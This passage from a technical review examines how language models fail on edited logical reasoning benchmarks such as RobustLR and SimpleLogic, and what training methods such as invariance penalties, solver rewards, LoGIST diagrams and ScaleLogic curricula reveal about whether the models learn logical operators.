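This contrast has the same weakness as the benchmark about Anne. The correct answer is True for every problem without a contradiction and Indeterminate for every problem with one. A program that always answered True would score 100% on chains of any length and 0% on contradictions, like most of the instruction-tuned models. The 128-step result is therefore weaker evidence of deduction than it looks. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may reflect a preference for certain answers, and they recommend balancing the labels.

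Models that reason at length before answering did better on the contradictions. The table shows how often six of these models answered Indeterminate on 20 problems for each position of the contradictory sentence.

| Model | Contradiction before the chain (%) | Contradiction after the chain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 75 | 70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 55 | 90 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 50 | 85 |
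| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50 | 75 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 25 | 60 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 10 | 5 |

Four of the six did clearly better when the contradiction came last, close to the question. But DeepSeek-R1 14B (52.5% overall) and a larger-scale run of Phi-4-reasoning-plus (47.5% overall) did better when it came first.

The result for gpt-oss-20b is the most informative because the model does not simply favor Indeterminate. It correctly answered True on every 128-step problem that it finished and on every problem with 128 irrelevant rules, so its change of answer on most of the contradictory problems must be a response to the conflict. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B also scored 72.5% overall on contradictions, but it was right on only 70% of the 128-step chains, so some of its success may come from a general tendency to give answers other than True.

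The prompt tells the models to rely only on the given rules but doesn't tell them to answer Indeterminate when those rules conflict. Islam and colleagues note that in classical logic any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, and that a wrong answer may reflect how a model understood the labels. A model could reasonably take Indeterminate to mean that the premises give too little information, not that they contradict each other. Asking the models whether all the sentences can be true together would test directly whether they detect the contradiction. Telling them how to answer when premises conflict would keep a misunderstanding of the label from looking like a failure to detect the conflict.

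### Missing information and impossible premises

Letting a model point out a flawed question in free text also avoids the dispute over labels. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) used this approach with arithmetic word problems. Some of the edited problems lacked essential information, and others had an impossible premise. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response identified the question as unanswerable.

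All four models recognized missing information in 92–95% of cases. o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini recognized impossible premises in only 7–8% of cases. They usually did the arithmetic and returned a number instead. The small model Phi-4-mini recognized impossible premises in 47% of cases, although it was the weakest of the four at ordinary arithmetic.

These results suggest that general-purpose models can be good at detecting a missing premise but poor at flagging an impossible one, even when no special label interferes. The prompt asked for a numerical answer, which may have discouraged the models from flagging problems, but they still flagged missing information under the same request. The results do not carry over directly to rule bases, because an impossible premise in a word problem need not contradict another stated sentence. One of the models under test also served as the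 judge.

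## Training on edited rule bases

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) describes adding altered problems to the training data as a common remedy for robustness failures. This is easy to do with rule bases because a solver can label any number of edited theories. But a model that passes an edit test after such training may have learned what AND, OR, NOT and "if ... then" mean, or it may only have learned to recognize the edits in its training data.

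### Retraining on LAVA's attacks

After attacking a model with LAVA, Gaskell and colleagues trained it further on the original and edited problems together. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after this extra training.

| Model | Edited, before | Edited, after | Original, before | Original, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 71.4 | 96.9 | 99.3 | 99.7 |
| RoBERTa-base | 69.9 | 94.9 | 97.9 | 98.6 |
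| DistilRoBERTa | 47.5 | 85.4 | 75.7 | 89.1 |

RoBERTa-large's error rate on the edited problems fell from 28.6% to 3.1%, and its accuracy on the originals did not drop. The model can evidently learn to answer such problems, so its earlier failures came from its training, not from a limit on what this kind of network can compute.

It is less clear how general the improvement is. The paper does not state whether the edited problems used for training and testing came from different theories. It also does not compare the results with those of a model given the same amount of extra training on randomly edited problems. DistilRoBERTa gained 13.4 points even on the original problems, so any additional training data might have produced some of its improvement.

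The attacker's edits also targeted the old model's weaknesses. Gaskell and colleagues did not train a new attacker from scratch against the retrained model to test for remaining weaknesses. If a new attacker also succeeded on about 28% of problems, the retraining would only have replaced old weaknesses with new ones. If its success rate stayed near 3%, the model would be robust to LAVA's three kinds of edit, but it might still not have learned the logic.

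Testing the retrained models on new kinds of edit would be even more informative. One test could use an attacker that can write rules about "someone", which LAVA cannot do. Another could use closed-world versions of the AND edits by Sanyal and colleagues, which add an unmet condition to an existing rule.

Gardner and colleagues designed contrast sets for evaluation. Training on them weakens them as a test, because edits of the same kind then become ordinary held-out problems. For example, a model trained on the AND edits could learn to answer Unknown whenever a condition occurs nowhere else in the theory. This would improve its score without teaching it that "and" requires both parts.

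### Augmentation with equivalent and altered text

In *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2021) extended each text with statements that follow from it by equivalence laws such as contraposition. They also created training examples that are nearly identical to existing ones but differ in logic, especially in negations and conditionals. Both additions improved accuracy.

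*LFC-DA* (2025) describes a method in which a search program applies logical laws to produce varied formulas, and a language model turns them into text. Training on this text improved pretrained models' accuracy on ReClor and LogiQA, two benchmarks of multiple-choice reasoning questions. Starting from formulas gives more control over the logic than asking a language model to invent new examples, but turning the formulas into text can still introduce mistakes.

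Neither result establishes robustness to edits, since a model can benefit from more varied text and still overlook an inserted "not".

### A penalty for treating equivalent rules differently

A good reasoner needs invariance, which means keeping its answer after a label-preserving edit, and sensitivity, which means changing it after a label-changing one. Training for either can damage the other, as Bao and colleagues found when they trained models on their theories about Anne in four stages:

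1. Supervised traces: The model learns to write out solutions that begin by checking the premises.
2. Preference training: For contradictory theories, the model receives pairs of solutions. One stops at the contradiction and the other carries on deducing. Training makes the solution that stops more probable relative to the other.
3. Invariance penalty: Training penalizes the model for giving different outputs when a program replaces the rules with equivalent ones.
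4. Solver reward: The model writes its own solutions, and a solver checks the final answers.

After the first two stages, a model can score 1.000 on the original rules but only 0.327 on the same rules rewritten with De Morgan's laws. All three models that Bao and colleagues fine-tuned in the ordinary way scored 1.000 on De Morgan rewrites, so the training that taught models to notice contradictions seems to have made them worse at recognizing equivalent rules.

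The third stage addresses this by comparing the model's predictions for two versions of a theory. At each position in a correct solution, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Let Pₜ be these probabilities at position t when the model reads the original rules, and Qₜ the probabilities when it reads the rewritten ones. For a solution of T tokens, the penalty is

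L_inv = (1 / 2T) Σₜ [KL(Pₜ ‖ Qₜ) + KL(Qₜ ‖ Pₜ)],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ_w P(w) log(P(w) / Q(w)).

The sum runs over all tokens w. The divergence depends on which set comes first, so the formula takes the average of both directions.

Suppose the next token can only be "True" or "False", and the model gives "True" a probability of 0.9 with the original rules and 0.5 with the rewritten ones. The two divergences are about 0.37 and 0.51, so the penalty at this position is 0.44. The penalty would be zero if both probabilities were 0.9, or if both were 0.1, even when the correct answer is True. Because it measures only agreement, Bao and colleagues add it to the usual training loss, which rewards the correct solution to the original problem.

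The penalty raised accuracy on rewrites from 0.741 to 0.999 but cut sensitivity from 1.0 to 0.47. The 0.47 figure matches the average of Qwen2's scores on deletions and contradictions after the third stage.

| Model and training | Unedited | Essential rule deleted | Contradiction | Several rewrites combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, stages 1–2 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.635 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, with penalty | 0.812 | 0.590 | 0.344 | 0.993 |
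| Qwen2-1.5B, with solver reward | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.773 |
| Qwen3-8B, stage 1 | 0.333 | 0.460 | 0.656 | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-8B, with penalty | 0.549 | 0.503 | 0.344 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3-8B, with solver reward | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Bao and colleagues attribute the loss of sensitivity to the penalty, which they say suppresses every change in output, including the necessary ones. The penalty compares only equivalent theories, so it does not directly penalize a model for reacting to a deleted rule. But a model can also reduce the penalty by relying less on the rules, and then it is likely to miss deletions too. This cannot easily explain why Qwen2's score on unedited theories also fell, from 1.000 to 0.812. The model may have partly forgotten what it learned in the earlier stages.

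### A solver as judge

In the fourth stage, the model receives a reward of +1 if its final answer matches the solver's and −1 if it does not. The training method is REINFORCE, which LAVA's attacker also uses. Half of the problems are unedited, and the rest are edited with a mixture of deletions, contradictions and equivalence rewrites. A single reward can encourage both invariance and sensitivity, because the correct answer stays the same after a rewrite and changes when an edit breaks a proof.

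The solver reward restored perfect scores on deletions and contradictions in both models. The 8B model also kept its perfect score on combined rewrites, but the 1.5B model's score fell from 0.993 to 0.773. Bao and colleagues attribute the drop to the smaller model's limited capacity, since its remaining errors were concentrated on problems that combine at least three laws.

The reward can teach invariance only if the solver gives equivalent theories the same answer. Bao and colleagues describe a solver that runs rules forward, which cannot use a contraposed rule to reach the original conclusion. The 8B model's perfect score suggests that the training still rewarded the intended answers, perhaps because the solver worked from the original rules.

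Bao and colleagues also trained models on a mixture of edited problems whose solutions did not check the premises. Qwen2 then scored 0.525 on unedited theories, compared with 0.988 when the solutions included the check. They conclude that the check matters more than the choice of data. The evidence on contradictions is unclear, because the paper gives Qwen2's score after training on the mixture as 0.972 in one table and 0.000 in another.

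### One template and a test of transfer

All these problems come from a single template. Bao and colleagues made 100 groups by changing the names and varying the rules, then used 80 for training and 20 for testing. A program with no general method of inference could do very well on the test groups by identifying the edit. If the theory contained the extra contradictory fact, the program would answer False to everything. If a rule were missing from the main chain, it would answer False to the conclusions that depended on that rule. Otherwise, it would give the answers to the unedited theory.

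The comparison with untrained models has the same problem, because GPT-4o had no training on the benchmark's convention for contradictions. It scored 56.0% on the contradictions, while both fully trained models scored 100%.

Bao and colleagues tested for transfer by training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, with the full method and evaluating it on two datasets it was not trained on. LogicNLI contains logic problems generated by a program, and MNLI contains pairs of ordinary English sentences.

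| Training | LogicNLI (%) | MNLI contradictions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.5 | 34.1 |
| Mixed edited problems | 65.2 | 41.5 |
| With premise check, without preference training | 92.4 | 78.3 |
| All four stages | 98.2 | 89.4 |

The improvement is large and extends to different vocabulary and sentence forms. But the MNLI test uses only pairs that contradict each other, so a program that always reported a contradiction would score 100%. According to the paper's caption, the LogicNLI results also come from a contradiction subset. Since every model also had to start by looking for a contradiction, the scores may partly reflect a greater tendency to report one. Accuracy on consistent pairs would show whether the models had become better at distinguishing them from contradictory ones. Neither dataset tests whether a model detects a deleted rule or recognizes a contraposed one.

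### LoGIST gives equivalent problems the same diagram

Liu and colleagues tried to achieve invariance without training on rewritten rules. Their method, LoGIST, converts each problem into a reduced ordered binary decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about simple claims. The questions come in a fixed order, and every path ends at 1 if the formula is true or 0 if it is false. The diagram omits questions that make no difference and merges identical parts. For a given order of questions, equivalent formulas produce the same diagram.

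Take the sentence "Erin is kind or round, and she is cold", with the questions in the order kind, round, cold:

- Is Erin kind? If yes, go to "cold". If no, go to "round".
- Is Erin round? If yes, go to "cold". If no, end at 0.
- Is Erin cold? If yes, end at 1. If no, end at 0.

The statement "Erin is kind and cold, or she is round and cold" produces the same three questions, connected in the same way. A rule and its contrapositive also have the same diagram.

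LoGIST builds one diagram from all the facts and rules in a problem. A small neural network, the encoder, turns the diagram into a list of numbers called an embedding. Liu and colleagues trained the encoder to give similar embeddings to diagrams with the same structure and different embeddings to diagrams with different structures. They then froze the encoder and trained the language model with extra connections that let several of its layers use the embedding. For Llama-3.1-8B, the additions total 312 million parameters and slow text generation by about 2%.

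The training set has 1,500 problems with ordinary if-then rules. The test sets have 900 new problems of this kind and rewritten versions of them, so the rewritten forms are new to the language model. The next table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-8B without LoGIST (before each arrow) and with it (after each arrow). PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods that reward correct final answers.

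| Training method | Accuracy, original form | Accuracy, mixed rewrites | Answers changed by mixed rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 68.3 → 69.3 | 63.5 → 65.1 | 19.0 → 15.8 |
| PPO | 71.0 → 70.8 | 61.8 → 64.2 | 30.6 → 13.9 |
| GRPO | 70.2 → 73.0 | 62.7 → 66.8 | 37.1 → 16.6 |

With reinforcement learning, LoGIST more than halves the share of answers that change, but accuracy on the mixed rewrites rises by only 1.6 to 4.1 points. Under GRPO, accuracy is still 6.2 points lower on the mixed rewrites than on the original form, compared with 7.5 points without LoGIST. Much of the added consistency must therefore come from models giving the same wrong answer twice. Liu and colleagues don't report how often the trained models change their answers when the same problem is repeated, so LoGIST may partly be making answers less random.

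The method also improved results on FOLIO, whose problems people wrote by hand. Llama's accuracy there rose from 62.1% to 65.0% with GRPO.

### The diagram already contains the answer

LoGIST's diagrams show whether a statement is True, False or Unknown, as well as the structure of the problem. For example, one theory has the fact "Erin is kind", a rule that she is quiet if she is kind, and a rule that she is smart if she is quiet. To judge the statement "Erin is smart", LoGIST starts the diagram with the question "Is Erin smart?". The answer "no" leads directly to 0 because the facts and rules cannot all hold unless she is smart, so the statement is True. The statement would be False if "yes" led directly to 0, and Unknown if neither answer did.

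Building the diagram for a simple statement like this solves the problem, since a short program could then read the answer from it. The language model's accuracy is at most 73.0%, so it extracts only some of the information in the diagram. LoGIST's gains show that giving equivalent problems the same form can help a language model, but they don't show that the model has learned to recognize the equivalence in English.

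Liu and colleagues also gave a model the same diagram as text in the prompt. With supervised training, accuracy on mixed rewrites rose only from 63.5% to 63.9%, and the share of changed answers rose from 19.0% to 21.3%. Training the encoder also helped. Qwen2.5-3B trained with GRPO scored 59.0% on mixed rewrites without LoGIST, 59.5% with an untrained encoder and 62.0% with a trained one.

In practice, a program would have to translate the English into formulas before building a diagram. When Llama did the translation, 73.6% of its translations of the mixed problems had the correct structure. LoGIST's accuracy was then 65.6%, compared with 66.8% with correct formulas and 62.7% without LoGIST. The method therefore tolerates translation errors fairly well. But a solver given the same translations should correctly answer nearly all the problems whose translations had the correct structure, and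 that alone would put its accuracy above 65.6%.

### Training on increasingly expressive logic

*How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) builds label-changing edits into every training problem. Its generator, ScaleLogic, creates proofs of four conclusions, then breaks three of them by deleting one fact or rule from each. If the logic includes negation, it may instead reverse the sign of one literal. The model has to identify the only conclusion that still follows. Each conclusion has a single proof, so one edit is enough to invalidate it. The edit can affect any part of the proof, so a model that stops before reaching the facts, as LAVA's victim models appeared to do, would often choose a conclusion whose proof is broken.

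The attributes are random strings of letters, so common knowledge doesn't help. The researchers also checked 1,000 problems from each configuration with the Z3 solver and found no wrong labels.

They trained the small language model Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on five logics, each adding something to the one before. For every logic, they measured how many training steps T the model needed to reach 90% accuracy on problems up to depth D. The results fit the formula

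T ∝ D^γ,

where a larger γ means that the cost of training rises faster with depth. The last column gives the highest average accuracy that any model trained on that logic reached on eight benchmarks of mathematics and science. The untrained model averaged 49.4%.

| Logic | γ | Cost of doubling the depth | Best benchmark average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If-then only | 1.05 | 2.1 times | 52.0 |
| Adds "and" | 1.67 | 3.2 times | 52.0 |
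| Adds "not" | 1.77 | 3.4 times | 53.9 |
| Adds "or" | 2.11 | 4.3 times | 56.2 |
| Adds rules about anyone | 2.60 | 6.1 times | 60.1 |

Training on richer logic takes more compute but improves performance on other tasks more. The number of training steps does not explain this, because after about 100 steps with each, the gain over the untrained model was 2.3 points with if-then rules alone and 6.3 points with the richest logic.

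Problems with "and" and "or" take more training because of the additional reasoning that a real "and" or "or" requires, not because of the words themselves. Wang and colleagues added the words to the simplest problems without changing the logic, as in "If Alice is furry and True, then Alice is small or False". The exponent γ was 0.98, about the same as the 1.06 for the plain version at the same depths.

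Negation was the hardest operator in RobustLR, but in ScaleLogic it raised γ less than disjunction did. When added to a logic that already had "and", negation raised γ from 1.47 to 1.60, while disjunction raised it to 1.95. The two results are compatible because ScaleLogic puts "or" in the heads of rules, so a model has to rule out alternatives or follow each of them to a shared conclusion, and none of ScaleLogic's proofs requires proof by contradiction.

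### Better answers without better transfer

The benefit also depends on the training method. Wang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B to imitate correct proofs and another with rewards for correct answers, using problems from the richest logic up to depth 8.

| Test | Untrained (%) | Imitation (%) | Reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ScaleLogic problems | 34.4 | 97.3 | 90.3 |
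| Average of eight benchmarks | 49.4 | 24.1 | 55.7 |
| Logical Deduction | 84.6 | 35.9 | 93.4 |
| ZebraLogic puzzles | 64.7 | 4.1 | 75.1 |

Imitation scored higher on new problems from the same generator but did much worse everywhere else. As with RobustLR, the in-distribution score poorly predicts which model will do better on other problems.

Wang and colleagues interpret the losses as specialization and forgetting. Imitation's failure to teach the logical operators would not alone explain losses this large, because the model could solve many of these problems before training. The imitation model scored 9.2% on GPQA-Diamond, one of the eight benchmarks, where guessing among four options would give about 25%. Many of its responses probably had no usable answer, perhaps because the model had learned a different answer format.

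One further copy was rewarded for using the right answer format and another at random, and neither copy's benchmark average improved. The gains from reinforcement learning therefore required rewarding correct answers. The model rewarded for correct answers also wrote mostly valid proofs. In a check of its correct answers, 94.6% of the steps it asserted followed from the theory, and its earlier steps supported the final answer in 89.4% of cases.

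Models trained on the richest logic to depths of 12 and 14 still fell to chance accuracy at about three times their training depth. Wang and colleagues did not test equivalence rewrites. Testing the trained models on contraposed versions of ScaleLogic problems would show whether they can use a rule in a form that their training proofs never required.

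## What failure under edits shows about learned logic

Sanyal and colleagues conclude from the contrast scores that fine-tuned models do not learn the meaning of the logical operators robustly and probably rely on spurious correlations. The argument behind a conclusion of this kind has four premises:

1. Anyone who has learned an operator answers correctly when an edit adds it to a rule.
2. The edited problems have the right labels.
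3. The edits require nothing beyond what training taught the model.
4. The model fails on the edited problems.

If all four premises are true, the model has not learned the operator. The premises are better supported for the AND, OR and NOT edits than for contraposition.

### People who know the operators also make mistakes

Sanyal and colleagues asked three computer science graduate students to label 30 randomly chosen theories from each of the six test sets. The students averaged 0.88 on the contrast sets (0.87 for AND, 0.94 for OR and 0.84 for NOT) and 0.91 on the equivalence sets. Their lowest score was 0.81, on contraposition.

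RoBERTa scored 0.79 on contraposition, and a gap of 0.02 means little with only 30 theories. If the students' scores were also weighted F1, and they got every original theory right, they got about 43% of the contraposed ones right. If they were instead equally accurate on both versions and their mistakes were independent, they got about 75% of each right. Either way, the students made many mistakes, but few people would conclude that they had never learned the word "not".

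The students' errors may have been slips, mistakes people make despite knowing better. Their agreement was 0.79 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With three equally common labels, this means that two students gave the same label to about 86% of problems. Because this figure is an average, it doesn't show whether the students missed the same contraposed theories, which would suggest a shared misunderstanding, or different ones, which would suggest slips.

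Slips should be scattered across problems and become rarer when the reasoner works more carefully. GPT-4o's mistakes on RobustLR partly fit this pattern, since its success rate rose from 79.6% to 97.9% when a program organized the proof into small steps. RoBERTa's mistakes on the contrast edits do not fit it, because they are heavily concentrated on Unknown versions and the model gives the same answer every time the question is repeated.

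A weaker premise is more plausible, namely that anyone who has learned an operator makes few mistakes with it and that those mistakes follow no simple pattern. Under this premise, RoBERTa's contrast-set results are still evidence that it has not learned the operators. Its overall score on contraposition is much weaker evidence, because people who know the operators score about the same.

### The labels depend on how "if" and "not" are read

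RobustLR's labels depend on several choices about meaning. "Or" includes the case where both parts hold, missing information makes a statement Unknown, and different attribute words are unrelated. "If" does not mean "only if", though in conversation it often does. A child who hears "If you finish your homework, you can watch television" will assume that unfinished homework means no television.

Someone who gave every rule an "only if" reading would disagree with some of the labels. Suppose Erin is kind but not round, and the rule is "If Erin is kind and round then she is smart". RobustLR labels "Erin is smart" Unknown, while the "only if" reading makes it False.

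The "only if" reading can explain only part of RoBERTa's mistakes on the AND edits. Of the four Unknown versions in each group, it affects only the two that state that Erin is not round. RoBERTa got at most 28% of all the Unknown versions right, so even if it missed every affected version, it must also have missed at least 44% of the others. A breakdown of which wrong labels the model gave would test the explanation directly, but Sanyal and colleagues report only its accuracy for each correct label.

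The students scored 0.87 on the AND edits, which is good evidence for the labels because it shows that people can mostly work them out from the English. The labels for contraposed rules are less secure because they require classical negation, and contradictory theories have no agreed label.

### What the training data could teach

The strongest objection to the argument is that, according to RobustLR's printed sampling algorithm, the two conditions of a training rule either both hold or both fail, so "and" and "or" always give the same result in training.

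Zhang and colleagues set the weights of a BERT model by hand, without training, so that each layer after the first applies every rule once. For each condition of a rule, the network produces a signal between 0.8 and 1 if the condition holds and between 0 and 0.2 if it does not. It adds up the signals and accepts the rule's head if the sum is high enough.

With two conditions, the sum is at least 1.6 when both hold, at most 0.4 when neither does, and between 0.8 and 1.2 when only one does. A threshold of 1.4 therefore implements "and", and a threshold of 0.6 implements "or". If the training problems never contain a rule with exactly one satisfied condition, both thresholds fit them perfectly.

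György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, prove a general result of this kind. Suppose two candidate rules give different answers on a fraction p of problems. Any learning method trained on fewer than 1/(2p) random examples then has, for at least one of the two rules, at least a one-in-four chance of failing to identify it when it is correct. RobustLR's training sets have 50,000 examples, so the result applies to any two readings of "and" that differ on fewer than one training problem in 100,000. They conclude that some shortcuts are unavoidable and not the fault of a particular learner.

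One could reply that a pretrained model should know "and", "or" and "not" before fine-tuning, since they are ordinary English words. The theorem allows for this, because a learner already biased toward the right rule can choose it without seeing an example that distinguishes the two rules. The same bias would mislead the learner if the other rule were correct.

The network that Sanyal and colleagues trained from random starting weights averaged 0.14 on the contrast sets, compared with 0.47 for the pretrained RoBERTa. They conclude that knowledge from pretraining is crucial for this task.

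The comparison is weak evidence about the operators in particular. On the equivalence sets, the network scored 0.33 on contraposition and 0.50 and 0.51 on the two merges, about what a program that gave every question the same answer would score if the labels were balanced. The network had probably not learned the task at all, so its low contrast score does not show that pretraining taught RoBERTa the meaning of "and".

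T5-3B scored 0.53 on the Unknown versions of the AND edits after training on rules that never contained "and". This result supports the reply better, although some of the score may come from a general tendency to answer Unknown.

Fine-tuning can also damage abilities a model already has. György and colleagues describe a 2023 result by Guy Van den Broeck, who started with a transformer whose weights solved a logic problem exactly. Further training on correct examples of the same problem made the solution inexact. Something similar may have happened to T5-3B when training on "or" lowered its score on those Unknown versions to 0.30.

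RoBERTa's failure shows that the fine-tuned model does not apply "and" reliably. It doesn't show that the pretrained model lacked the word's meaning, or that a network of this kind could not learn it from better data.

### How much failure is enough

Whether a score of 0.47 means a model has "not learned" the rule depends on the standard. György and colleagues argue for exact learning, which requires a correct answer to every well-formed problem. By this standard, a single wrong answer shows that a model has not learned the rule, but the graduate students also fail this standard.

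Measured against people instead, RoBERTa's 0.47 is far below the students' 0.88 on the contrast sets, so the conclusion survives there.

### Failure on the same logic without any edits

Zhang and colleagues provide independent evidence that avoids most of these objections. Their problems, called SimpleLogic, have no negation, no "or" and no Unknown label. Each problem uses 5 to 30 attributes from a fixed list of 150 adjectives, and its rules have one to three conditions joined by "and". Proofs have up to six steps. The BERT model with hand-set weights solves all of them, so the network is large enough for the task.

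The SimpleLogic problems were generated either by drawing facts and rules at random and computing the label (rules first) or by fixing the truth values and choosing facts and rules to fit (labels first). Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem, but they differ in how often they produce each kind. Each dataset had 560,000 problems. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent by number of reasoning steps.

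| Training problems | Test problems | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rules first | Labels first | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Labels first | Labels first | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Labels first | Rules first | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 95.6 |
| Both | Labels first, more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

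Training on both kinds of problem, an apparent fix, failed when Zhang and colleagues slightly changed the labels-first method so that conclusions had more alternative proofs. Accuracy on six-step problems fell to 55.2%, close to guessing.

They also tested how much the number of rules contributed to the failure. They built a rules-first dataset in which that number no longer predicted the label for theories with up to 80 rules. To do this, they generated ten times as many problems and discarded most of them. The original rules-first model scored 88.3% on six-step problems in this balanced set, compared with 95.5% on ordinary ones, so it had been using the number of rules. A model trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on six-step labels-first problems, up from 57.3%. Counting rules therefore explains some of the failure, but a large part remains unexplained.

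Removing every such regularity is impractical. The number of facts and the average number of conditions per rule also help predict the label, and combinations of such features predict it better. For one combination of these two features with the number of rules, 99.1% of the problems had the label True. Balancing that combination alone would require generating at least 55.6 times as many problems.

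Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT has not learned to reason, which is right if reasoning means following the correct procedure on every problem. But the rules-first model still scored 99.3% on two-step problems from the other method, so it seems to have learned something general about short proofs. The labels-first model looks much more like it learned only a shortcut, since it fell to 66.9% on one-step problems.

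### Three explanations and their predictions

A model that fails under edits may have learned only a shortcut. It may instead have learned part of a correct procedure and handle, for example, short proofs but not long ones, or positive conditions but not negated ones. Or it may reason correctly but misread the sentences. These explanations predict different results on new edits.

| New edit | Shortcut only (counting rules) | Partial procedure (stops before the facts) | Sound logic, faulty reading |
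|---|---|---|---|
| Add many irrelevant rules | More answers of True | Little change | Little change |
| Delete a fact needed for a one-step proof | Misses it | Notices it | Notices it |
| Delete a fact needed for a five-step proof | Misses it | Misses it | Notices it |
| Replace familiar words with unfamiliar ones | No change | No change | Many more mistakes |

Each prediction in the table assumes a model with only one of the three problems, but a real model can combine all three. Other shortcuts would cause different mistakes. For instance, a model that matches words would be sensitive to new vocabulary but not to the number of rules.

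The results so far point to different explanations for different models. A partial procedure that handles conclusions better than conditions best fits the larger T5 models. They reversed their answers on most negated heads, so they were not simply ignoring edits, and RobustLR's edits keep the kind of vocabulary they saw in training. Gaskell and colleagues observed that RoBERTa accepts long proofs with a missing starting fact, which also suggests a partial procedure. Faulty reading is the most likely explanation for Clark and colleagues' template-trained model, which did badly on crowdworkers' paraphrases of logic it handled well in template English.

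For operators, faulty reading is hard to separate from faulty logic. If a model treats "and" as "or" in every rule, it may be misreading the word or it may not have learned conjunction, and both explanations predict the same answers. To tell them apart, a tester has to express the same logic without the word. For example, "If Erin is kind and round then she is smart" is equivalent to "If Erin is kind, then she is smart provided that she is round". A model that handled the second wording and failed on the first would have a problem with the word "and".

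### Looking inside the model

The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* notes that researchers usually judge reasoning by a model's outputs, because its internal workings remain largely opaque. Studies of small models show that examining those workings can add to what researchers learn from outputs.

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Deductive Logic in Language Models*, gave models five rules such as A → B and asked whether another rule, such as A → F, followed from them. They trained one small model to give only the answer and found that it succeeded by counting distinct letters, because every problem with a negative answer in that version of the data contained one extra letter. After they removed this regularity, a larger answer-only model memorized its training problems and guessed on new ones.

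A two-layer model that learned to write out each step reached about 100% accuracy on new problems after training on only 3,072 examples. To continue a chain from B, it searched the given rules for one that starts with B and copied the letter after the arrow. On average, over 99% of the relevant attention went to the correct place, which is direct evidence that the model followed the rules. A contrast edit could also have exposed the model that counted letters, but only if the edit broke the chain without changing the number of letters.

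In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of faulty reading. They trained small transformers to write out forward inference on rules about arbitrary symbols. The models did well on problems with symbols from their training data but failed on problems with new ones.

Part of the cause was in the vectors that represent the symbols. When training includes a standard penalty on large weights, each step can pull the vectors of unused symbols closer together. For ordinary gradient descent, the researchers prove that

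new distance ≤ (1 − λη + ηr²p) × old distance,

where λ is the strength of the penalty, η the size of the training step, r a limit on the size of the network's internal output, and p the highest probability that the model gives to either unused symbol. As the model learns never to output these symbols, p approaches zero and the distance shrinks with every step. Eventually "If A then B" looks almost like "If A then A".

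Freezing the vectors at their random starting values during training let the models solve problems made entirely of new symbols. These models were trained separately, so the result doesn't prove that the failing ones had learned an equally general procedure. It does show that a failure on new words can disappear without any change to the logic in the training data.

Evidence about larger models is less detailed. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the words stating the facts continue to influence the computation after the model first processes them. Middle layers use these words to look up values, and late layers use them again in harder problems, such as those with two steps. A similar test on RobustLR could show whether "round" affects the computation at all when a model wrongly applies a rule that requires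 "kind and round".

Maltoni and Ferrara note that studies of pretrained models usually cover problems with only a few rules, and often cannot rule out that the patterns they find are sophisticated shortcuts. They add that studies of small models show what a transformer can learn, but larger models may solve the same problems differently.

### Why passing is weak evidence too

Gardner and colleagues stress that a contrast set can reveal a mistake but cannot show that there are no others. This is true of even very large tests. If a model answered 20,000 random edited problems without a mistake, one could be 95% confident that its error rate on problems from the same generator was below about 0.015%, but its error rate on problems from a different generator would still be unknown. A model that Zhang and colleagues trained on both kinds of problem passed two broad tests before failing a third.

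Edits of a kind the model never saw in training are more informative. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a small example with chains of length 12. The training problems required at most four steps, but the trained model solved every test problem requiring up to 11 steps by following the chain link by link. A shortcut that worked only for short chains would have failed on the longer problems.

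For RobustLR, a tester could train a model on rules with two conditions and test it on rules with four, leaving a different condition unmet each time. A model that checks only the first two conditions would fail whenever the unmet condition was the third or fourth. The training problems would need to include rules with exactly one satisfied condition, because otherwise a failure could again result from a gap in the training data.
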